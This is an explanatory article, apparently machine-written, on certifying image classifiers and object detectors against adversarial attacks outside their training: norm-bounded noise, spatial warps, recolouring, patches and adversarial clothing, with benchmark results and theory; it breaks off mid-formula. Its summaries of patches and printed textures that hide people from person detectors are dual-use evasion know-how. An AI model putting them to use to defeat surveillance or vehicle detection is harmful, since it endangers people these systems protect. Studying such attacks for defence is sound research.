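# Certifying vision systems against kinds of attack not used in training

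## What does it mean to certify that a vision system is robust?

A vision system is software that identifies what camera images show. Most current systems use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to many millions of internal numbers (weights). Training adjusts these weights until the function gives the right answers on labelled example images. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make it fail. A model can withstand one kind of alteration and fail badly against another, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which alterations it covers.

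Two kinds of vision system recur in this research. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture ("banana"), with a level of confidence. An object detector has a harder task, which *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as classifying and locating every object in the image at once. It proposes many boxes, each with a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. So besides making a person look like something else, an attacker can make the person vanish from the output by pushing the score of the person's box below the threshold. Much of the work on detectors concerns people for this reason, with surveillance cameras and self-driving cars in mind.

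### Adversarial examples and the main attack families

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known picture of one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after the addition of noise too faint to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

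Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why so little noise can change a model's output so much. Suppose a model adds up its n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, changes the total by εmn. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, so shifts too small to see individually can add up to a large change in the output. Neural networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. The one-step attack they built on this idea fooled a range of networks.

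The panda is an example of a norm-bounded attack, which adds noise to the whole image and keeps the size of that noise within a perturbation budget, written ε. A digital photograph usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the budget as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker raise or lower each number in the image independently by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ1 limits the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Under either one, an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

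Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 change, yet the picture looks the same. Their attack exploits this by moving pixels instead of recolouring them. It searches for small displacements and keeps them smooth by penalising differences in how neighbouring pixels move. The resulting spatial warp slightly bends the strokes of a handwritten digit, so that the classifier outputs the wrong digit while a person still reads the right one. The attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time against three ordinary digit classifiers.

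Colour shifts rely on a similar gap between measured and perceived change. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes an attack that recolours the entire image with one function, so pixels that start the same colour end the same colour. All the red pixels might turn light red, for instance. Because edges and shading survive, the attacker can make larger changes than independent noise would allow before anyone notices. The attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to 3.0%.

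An attacker using an adversarial patch does not try to hide the change to the image. The pixels can change by any amount, but only within a limited area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the new image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many training images, positions, sizes and rotations at once, so it works in scenes its maker has never seen, and anyone can print a copy.

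A patch on clothing has to face the camera to work, and when the wearer turns, only a creased fragment of it is visible. To avoid this, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, generated a repeating pattern in which any local piece is itself an attack. They printed it on polyester, made a T-shirt, a skirt and a dress from the cloth, and filmed three people turning slowly two metres from a camera. The clothes hid their wearers from a person detector. *AdvTiles* (2026), a later work on adversarial textures, builds camouflage patterns from small optimised tiles and makes them into wearable clothes. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

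The families of attack differ in what access the attacker needs. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, note that changing pixel values directly means breaking into the camera system, whereas a patch or a patterned shirt only has to be in view, so they call patches and textures "physically realizable". Other attacks may also work in the physical world, though. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which finely altered images still fooled classifiers after printing, and Laidlaw and Feizi thought that uniform colour changes might survive there better than pixel noise. Still, for a camera in a public place, patterned clothing is a much more plausible threat than pixel noise of 8/255.

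Each of these attack families specifies, for any given image, the set of altered images that the attacker may substitute for it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as a rule of this kind. The standard defence starts from the set of altered images.

### Training against a chosen attack

Adversarial training means training the model on attacked images, generated afresh as it learns. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes it as the most reliable defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that most later work uses:

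$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here E is the average over images x and their correct labels y, f is the model, θ is its weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and the outer minimum means that the developer looks for weights that make the average of this loss as small as possible.

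In practice the developer alternates between the two. One training step in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255, goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images and add random noise within the budget to each.
2. For every pixel value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value two levels in the harmful direction, then pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original.
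4. Repeat the second and third operations until the attack has made seven moves.
5. Adjust the weights so that the loss on these attacked images falls.

Take a pixel value of 120 that the random start puts at 123. If brightening it keeps hurting the model, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the budget pulls back to 128, where it stays. The last operation is the ordinary update of neural network training, except that it uses the attacked images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes it as

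$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta} L(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i)$$

where N is the number of images in the batch, δ* the change that the attack found for each image and η the size of the adjustment. The next batch faces a new attack, because the weights have moved. A classical theorem of optimisation (Danskin's) justifies updating the weights at the worst-case image, although its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks; Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the loss falls anyway.

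The training gave partial protection. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack used in training, while the same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. At large budgets, networks trained on a one-step attack, which takes less compute, learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one, even though both attacks stayed within the same set S. Robustness therefore depends on how hard the developer searches for attacks during training, as well as on which changes S permits.

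Switching to another family of attacks means redefining S, but the min-max structure stays the same. For patches, Li and colleagues multiply the change by a mask that is zero outside a small region, and let pixel values inside the region change by up to their full range. S still has to be defined before training begins, and the formula does not constrain the model on images outside S.

### Two meanings of "certify"

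In the research literature, to certify a model's robustness is to prove something about it. Given an image x and a set S of allowed changes, a robustness proof establishes that

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Adversarial training aims at a related guarantee but does not provide it. Mądry and colleagues observed that if the worst-case loss is small enough, then by definition no allowed attack can fool the network. But training measures the loss only at the worst change a search finds, and they conceded that much worse changes might exist in isolated spots the search missed. A proof, which requires different methods, removes that doubt for only one image and one set S of allowed changes. A proof for noise up to 8/255, for example, does not cover stickers. A proof also does not establish that the answer is correct, because a model that mislabels the clean photograph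 can provably give the same wrong label after every change in S.

Outside research, certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets stated requirements, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines it. The page uses "conformity assessment" more broadly, for any process that demonstrates that such requirements are met. The EU's AI Act limits the term to high-risk AI systems. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether such a system fulfils the requirements in one section of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes an internal route from a third-party one, and only the third-party route would count as certification in ISO's vocabulary. A certificate does not by itself provide "contractual or other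 legal guarantees", according to a note in ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the standard that defines these terms, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* glossary entry quotes.

A robustness proof holds without exception within a tiny scope, while a product certificate covers every unit sold but is only as strong as its requirements. If those requirements call for 80% accuracy under pixel noise, a detector can meet them and still miss anyone wearing a shirt with a pattern designed to fool it. "Certified robust" could describe either a proof or a product certificate, and a buyer who confuses the two will be badly misled about what has been ruled out.

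### Which attacks the developer and the assessor know

Both meanings depend on a list of attacks, and different people use different lists. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a public ranking of defences against many attacks, formalises this with two sets. K is the set of attacks that can occur once the system is in use, and K_learner is the set the developer drew on when building the model. Even noise with an ℓ2 budget of 0.50 and noise with a budget of 0.51 count as separate attacks, so a developer can prepare for the right family of attacks without including the exact attack that occurs in use.

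The frame then works as a game. The environment fixes K and K_learner, the developer trains a model using only K_learner, and the developer wins if the model's error against K is within an agreed factor of the lowest error that any model of that type could reach. The error can be an average over K or the error under the worst attack in it, and the choice matters a great deal, since under the worst-case measure one effective attack is enough to lose. How the two sets overlap gives three settings:

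- Full knowledge: K and K_learner are the same. The developer has trained for every attack that will come.
- Partial knowledge: the developer knows some of K. An attacker might use any alteration that leaves a human's judgement of the image unchanged, for example, while the developer can only write down a few of these, such as norm-bounded noise.
- No knowledge: the sets have nothing in common. The developer prepared for imperceptible noise, and the attacker uses only patches.

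Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic setting for image classification, because attackers will invent new methods and can still use the old ones.

Certification adds an assessor, and the attacks that the assessor actually runs form a third set, K_test, which is not in the 2023 frame. Ideally K_test would equal K, but it cannot, because K includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) complained that evaluations at the time took the shortcut of making K_test roughly equal to K_learner, which made defences look better than they were. They proposed six attacks for testing only, including artificial fog and snow that an optimiser arranges to mislead the model, and advised developers not to train on them. They also said that passing would not guarantee robustness against all conceivable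 attacks.

Using three sets lets us distinguish two terms that the literature tends to confuse. An attack is unseen if the developer did not use its family in training, whether or not the assessor knows about it. It is unforeseen if neither the developer nor the writers of the test had thought of its family. Every unforeseen attack therefore lies outside both K_learner and K_test, but an attack outside both sets is not always unforeseen, since an assessor may know about it and leave it out because running it would take too many resources.

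Researchers define "unforeseen" attacks differently. Kang and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know about it. In 2022, Dai and colleagues found other researchers applying the word to any attack absent from training. They proposed a stricter definition, in which the attacker can do everything the developer trained for and more. That definition excludes an attacker who uses only patches against a model trained only on noise, which is probably the case that most worries the buyer of a security camera.

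Li and colleagues give a clear example of an unseen attack. They trained detectors on a mixture of patches and faint noise over the whole image, then tested them against two kinds of adversarial clothing. The clothing textures were not used in training, but the testers knew about them from the start.

An unforeseen attack can only be identified in hindsight, and the spatial warp is about the closest published example. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues released networks that they had trained on ℓ∞ noise and tested on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. Seven months later, Xiao and colleagues wrote that all current attack methods directly modified pixel values. Their warp misled adversarially trained models more consistently than the older attacks did. Once it was published, any assessor could add warps to a test, so warps were still unseen by a model trained only on noise but no longer unforeseen.

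## Does training against one kind of small perturbation protect against others?

Training against one kind of small perturbation protects only partly against others, and the amount of protection varies greatly between attack families. Researchers measure this with cross-tests, training each image classifier on one attack and then running the other attacks on it. In these tests, training on ℓ∞ noise gives good protection against recolouring, some against ℓ2 noise and almost none against spatial warps.

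### ImageNet-UA

The largest early cross-test is ImageNet-UA, the benchmark for which Kang and colleagues designed their test-only attacks. They adversarially trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks, using photographs from 100 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Developers commonly train on two of these attacks, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. The benchmark reserves the other six for testing: ℓ1 noise, fog, snow, "elastic" (a smoothed version of the spatial warp), "JPEG" (which alters the image in its JPEG-compressed form) and "Gabor" (which covers the image with patterned noise).

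Kang and colleagues test each attack at six strengths, because testing at only one can be misleading. For example, a model trained on ℓ2 noise appears well defended against weak elastic warps, but tests with stronger warps show that its protection does not carry over. For each attack, they chose a range that starts where a model trained on that attack still does about as well as an ordinary model does on clean images, and ends where accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Within that range, they picked the six strengths that came closest in difficulty to six ℓ∞ budgets.

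The score for one attack A is called UAR, for Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of the tested model M under the attack at strength ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues could reach at that strength by training a standard network on attack A itself. Call such a network a specialist. A UAR of 100 then means that the tested model does as well as the specialists. The overall score, mUAR, is the plain average over the six test-only attacks:

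$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(\ell_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

For ℓ∞ noise with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255, the specialists' accuracies fall from 84.6% at the weakest to 12.9% at the strongest and add up to 362.8. A UAR of 72.1 means that the tested model's accuracies add up to about 262, or 44% on average. Because the formula divides one sum by the other, the strongest attacks, where even the specialists' accuracy is low, have little effect on the score. A model that matched the specialists at the first five budgets and got every image wrong at the sixth would still score 96.

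| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

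Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32 increases the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 (peaking at 89.1 at a budget of 16) but lowers the score on the six test-only attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tests only with ℓ∞ noise would judge the model trained at 32 to be better than the one trained at 4, even though it is worse on average against the test-only attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that training at large budgets fits the model to ℓ∞ noise and makes it less robust to other attacks.

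Lower clean accuracy alone does not explain the fall in mUAR. Clean accuracy drops from 83.9% to 70.8%, and a model that misreads more clean images will also misread more attacked ones. But the model trained on ℓ2 noise at the largest budget has even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and its mUAR is still 50.5. A lack of weak attacks in training does not explain the fall either, because the training procedure drew each attack's strength at random between zero and the maximum.

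ℓ∞ training helps, since even at budget 32 the model's mUAR is more than twice that of an ordinary model. The score is flat between budgets 4 and 8 and falls at larger budgets. Training on ℓ2 noise is better for broad protection, because it helped substantially against every test-only attack except fog. It still falls far short of training against each attack directly, where the best models score above 80 and often above 90.

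These figures come from the second version of the paper, which Kang and colleagues first released in August 2019. The fourth version, from October 2023, has Maximilian Kaufmann as first author and a different benchmark under the same name. Kaufmann and colleagues provide nineteen attacks and score models on eight of them, using the full ImageNet collection. Four of the eight, elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor, carry over from the earlier benchmark. Of the four new ones, one overlays rings like wood grain, another overlays coloured polygons, and the other two imitate a glitching display and a coarsely pixelated picture. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at a single medium strength. Unlike mUAR, it involves no division by a specialist's accuracy, so a UA2 of 10 cannot be compared with an mUAR of 42.

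On the 2023 benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a standard mid-sized network) scores 1.6. Training it on ℓ∞ noise raises this to 6.4, 7.9 and 10.0 at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels, and the best ℓ2-trained version reaches 13.9. ℓ2 training therefore keeps its advantage on a mostly new set of attacks. The reversal at large ℓ∞ budgets does not appear, but the experiments stop at 8, just where the earlier curve levelled off, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

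### Which training protects against which attack

An average over six or eight attacks hides the differences between them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) includes a CIFAR-10 table that lists attacks separately. Each row is a ResNet-50 trained with a different method. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The last column gives the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks.

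| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | Spatial warp | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial warp | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

The model trained on ℓ∞ noise keeps 49.0% accuracy under that noise, 19.2% under ℓ2 noise and 4.8% under warps. The model trained on ℓ2 noise keeps 47.8% under that noise, 39.5% under ℓ∞ noise and 7.8% under warps. Oddly, both models are more accurate under recolouring, which neither trained on, than under the noise they trained on.

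That oddity is a reason to compare models within each column. Recolouring at this budget is a fairly mild attack, and the model trained against it reaches 65.0% accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained model reaches 84% of that figure, but only 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on ℓ2 noise and 9% of the accuracy of the model trained on warps, each measured against its own attack. A network of the same type can keep 53.9% accuracy against warps if it trains on them, so a defence is possible, but training on ℓ∞ noise provides almost none of it.

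Protection between two kinds of perturbation can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In 2019 Laidlaw and Feizi found that models trained on warps remain very vulnerable to noise and recolouring, and that protection carries over better between noise and recolouring. In the later table, it carries over mostly from noise to recolouring. Training on ℓ∞ noise gives 54.5% accuracy under recolouring, while training on recolouring gives only 8.5% under ℓ∞ noise, so a developer can't infer from a good result in one direction that the reverse will hold.

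The last column is lower than the single-attack columns because different attacks break different images. The ℓ∞-trained model classifies 4.8% of images correctly under warps, but only 1.0% correctly under every one of the four attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues also built an attack that can change an image in any way that keeps a neural network's estimate of how different it looks small. This attack cut the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy to 0.0% and the ℓ2-trained model's to 0.3%.

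The attack budgets in the CIFAR-10 table were not matched for severity, so a bad result might only reflect a generous budget. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, on the same 100 ImageNet classes that Kang and colleagues had used. They showed people pairs of images, one original and one attacked, asked whether the two were the same, and used the answers to set budgets at which five attacks were about equally noticeable. The ℓ∞-trained model kept 55.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, but only 3.7% under ℓ2 noise and 4.6% under warps, which is at least as lopsided as on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2-trained model transferred much better, with 41.0% under ℓ2 noise, 46.1% under ℓ∞ noise and 22.8% under warps. Mismatched budgets therefore do not explain the weak transfer from ℓ∞ training, and these results strengthen the case for ℓ2 training as the baseline.

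Other kinds of defence can do better on the CIFAR-10 attacks. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a system that cleans each image before classifying it. On 512 test images, they reported accuracy of 71.2% under ℓ∞ noise, 73.4% under ℓ2 noise and 56.4% under warps.

### MultiRobustBench

By 2023, researchers claimed that many defences could resist several attacks, but they had tested each defence on a different small selection. For MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, recolouring, spatial warps, elastic warps, two versions of the JPEG attack, and attacks limited by estimated visual difference. None of the models had been trained on all nine types.

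The main measure is the competitiveness ratio (CR). For each attack P in the test set K, it divides the accuracy of the tested model h by acc*(P), the accuracy of a specialist. The average and worst-case versions are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname{E}_{P\in K}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}.$$

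In principle, acc* is the best accuracy any model could reach. Nobody knows that number, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by averaging three runs of a small network (ResNet-18) trained on the attack in question. A large model can therefore score above 100 on an individual attack. The ratio resembles UAR, but it is calculated separately at each attack strength and then averaged, so a total failure at the strongest setting lowers the score as much as a total failure at the weakest.

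In the standings published with the benchmark, a model trained on all three kinds of norm-bounded noise with extra data has the best average score, 67.76. Its training covered about 9% of the attacks in the test. A model trained on ℓ2 noise alone, with a million synthetic images added to its training data, is second with 65.44, though its training covered less than 3% of the attacks. This strong result from such narrow training agrees with the advice of Kang and colleagues to use ℓ2 training as a baseline.

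The best worst-case score is 3.30. Because the score is a ratio to a specialist's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, the model with this score has at most 3.3% accuracy against at least one attack. Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10%. The other 15 models scored lower, so every model did worse than random guessing in its worst case.

This result looks somewhat harsher than it is because the benchmark includes stronger attacks than those used in training. Its ℓ2 budgets go up to 2.5, while the models with ℓ2 training had used about 0.5, and its ℓ∞ budgets go up to roughly 25/255, against 8/255 in training. Some of the worst-case failures may therefore come from the strength of the attacks rather than their kind, and a single minimum can't separate the two. Still, the scores for individual attack types suggest that the kind matters. Averaged over all strengths, the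 best scores among the 16 models were only 38.48 on elastic warps and 50.35 on the original spatial warps, and neither of the models that achieved them was among the top three overall.

Dai and colleagues also measure how abruptly protection ends. Their stability constant compares an attack the model trained on with another attack of nearly the same difficulty, where difficulty means the specialist's error rate and "nearly" means within three percentage points. It is the largest ratio, over all such pairs, of the change in the tested model's accuracy to the change in difficulty:

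$$L=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

Here s is the difficulty, P₁ comes from the training attacks, and P₂ comes from the test attacks. A lower constant is better. The model with the best average score has a constant of about 1,901, so two attacks whose difficulty differs by a hundredth of a percentage point could leave its accuracy 19 points apart. The runner-up's constant is about 458. Because tiny differences in difficulty can make the ratio very large, the exact values probably don't mean much, but they are a reason not to assume that an attack of similar difficulty will do similar damage.

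### Why average and worst-case scores disagree

The average describes an attacker who picks from the list at random, and the minimum describes one who knows which attack works best. In the CIFAR-10 table above, dividing each accuracy by that of the specialist gives the ℓ∞-trained model ratios of 100%, 40%, 9% and 84% for ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, warps and recolouring, with an average of 58% and a minimum of 9%. The ℓ2-trained model has ratios of 81%, 100%, 14% and 82%. Its average is 69%, but against an attacker who knows to use warps it has only 14% of the specialist's accuracy.

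An average also depends on which attacks the test includes. MultiRobustBench gives all its attacks equal weight, and three of its nine types are norm-bounded noise. Adding more kinds of noise would raise a noise-trained model's average, whereas adding attacks can never raise its minimum score. Averages make sense if one knows how often each attack will occur, which is plausible for accidental damage to images but much less so when someone is trying to defeat a camera.

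A buyer learns nothing from a worst-case score if the list of attacks includes one that no model can resist, because every model then gets a very low score. Dai and colleagues raise this problem with the usual "all attacks at once" accuracy, so they divide by the specialist's accuracy. With that correction, a score of 3.30 means that a small network with the right training was about 30 times as accurate on the attack in question as the model being scored.

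The choice of score changes which model ranks first as well as how good it looks. The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth, fifth and sixth on average score, and they have the lowest clean accuracy of the 16, around 72%. The choice also affects which training decisions look sensible. When Dai and colleagues trained models on attacks limited by estimated visual difference, extra synthetic data raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the models became weaker against elastic warps. A developer who tunes a product to raise its average score could make that weakness worse without noticing.

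### Larger pretrained models and results from 2025

Most of the models above are small by current standards and learned from a limited set of labelled images. Large pretrained models learn from much more data, and some resist unfamiliar attacks without any adversarial training. In the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues got their highest UA2 score, 27.7, from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without human labels. A ViT-base network scored 25.8 after adversarial training on ℓ∞ noise at 4/255. Both scored far higher than the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 (10.0), but they still fail on almost three quarters of attacked images.

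DINOv2 and the ViT have similar averages but nearly opposite weaknesses. When the attack overlays coloured polygons, DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and the ViT keeps 8.1%. Under the JPEG attack, DINOv2 keeps 14.3% and the ViT keeps 52.6%. A large ConvNeXt-V2 network has 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise at 4/255, yet its UA2 of 19.2 is almost double that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues found that robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to the other attacks are correlated across all the models they tested, but with exceptions this large, an ℓ∞ test can't replace tests against other attacks.

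The most encouraging results are from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which studied the use of adversarial training to adapt pretrained networks to new tasks. The experiments combined 40 pretrained networks with two training objectives and three adaptation methods, on six small datasets. Training used only ℓ∞ noise, at 4/255, while the tests also included ℓ1 noise, ℓ2 noise and non-adversarial damage such as blur. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best combinations stayed above 80% accuracy on every test. The best combination overall averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests, including clean images.

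In the same study, models that ranked high on one test tended to rank high on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.80 over all models, 0.85 for the large ones (80 to 90 million weights) and 0.61 for the small ones. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because a network that is better at the task will rank higher on every test, with or without an attack. The accuracies above 80% are better evidence, and suggest that protection can carry over well from one norm to another when the pretrained network is good.

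*A Guide to Robust Generalization* did not test adversarial warps or recolouring, the families where transfer was weakest in earlier tests, and its ℓ∞ budget was half that of the CIFAR-10 table. The results on warps from Laidlaw, Kang, Dai and their colleagues date from 2020 to 2023, so they describe models several generations older than those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may well do better, as DINOv2 did, but good results under ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise would not be enough to show that.

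## Why does protection weaken outside the trained family, and can training extend it?

Protection weakens for two main reasons. Resisting one attack family can force a model to rely on exactly the image features that another family destroys. Adversarial training also does not directly constrain the model's behavior outside S, the set of image changes used in training. Adding attack families to S extends protection fairly well to those families. Methods meant to protect against attacks outside S have achieved less, and they often reduce clean accuracy considerably.

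### How robustness to two families can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the conflict is sometimes unavoidable, using an artificial task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

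The feature x₀ is strong, since it matches the label with probability p₀. The other d features are weak. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only η in the direction of the label, so it is almost useless for predicting the label by itself. Their sum predicts the label well because the random parts largely cancel out.

Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. For an input labelled +1, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by that amount, moving the average sum from 200 to −200. A classifier that uses the sum is then wrong about 98% of the time. But the same budget only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using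 the whole budget on the weak features only lowers their average sum from 200 to 198.

A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists ℓ∞ noise but fails under ℓ1 noise, and a classifier that uses the sum of the weak features does the opposite. Using both doesn't help. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features of an input labelled +1, and an ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an input labelled −1. In both cases the strong feature then usually points to +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same probability distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

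Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels each way). A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails when the attacker hides it among the weak ones, and a classifier that ignores those positions has only the weak features left, which ℓ∞ noise can override. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. A similar effect may partly explain why noise-trained models fail almost completely under spatial warps.

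Real photographs are far more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results on such simple distributions may not hold in practice. They hypothesize that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the weak features.

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, give an argument about noise and colour changes that does not depend on one artificial dataset. It concerns the gradient g, which describes how fast the loss grows as each pixel value changes. For small budgets, the damage from noise is proportional to the length of g, while the damage from colour changes depends only on the part of g that lies along the colour directions. To classify images at all, the model needs a gradient with some minimum component C along a direction u that matters for the task. In the Euclidean case, the shortest gradient that meets this requirement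 has length C/‖u‖. If the model must also ignore colour changes, g has to be at right angles to all the colour directions, and its shortest possible length becomes

$$\frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}(u,V_c)}$$

where V_c is the space of colour directions and dist is the distance from u to that space. If u makes an angle of 30 degrees with V_c, the gradient has to be twice as long, so a small amount of noise does twice the damage. At 80 degrees the extra length is under 2%. The theorem shows that colour robustness has a price in noise robustness, but the price may be tiny, and the argument covers only small changes. It is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that training on noise gives good protection against mild recolouring.

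### What training on one family implies about another

Even where no conflict exists, a developer who trains on one family needs some reason to expect good behaviour on another. In their 2022 work on unforeseen attacks, Dai and colleagues derived an upper limit on the extra loss. Let S be the set of altered images used in training and T a larger set that contains S. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

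$$V(h,N)=\operatorname{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

The extra loss then satisfies

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

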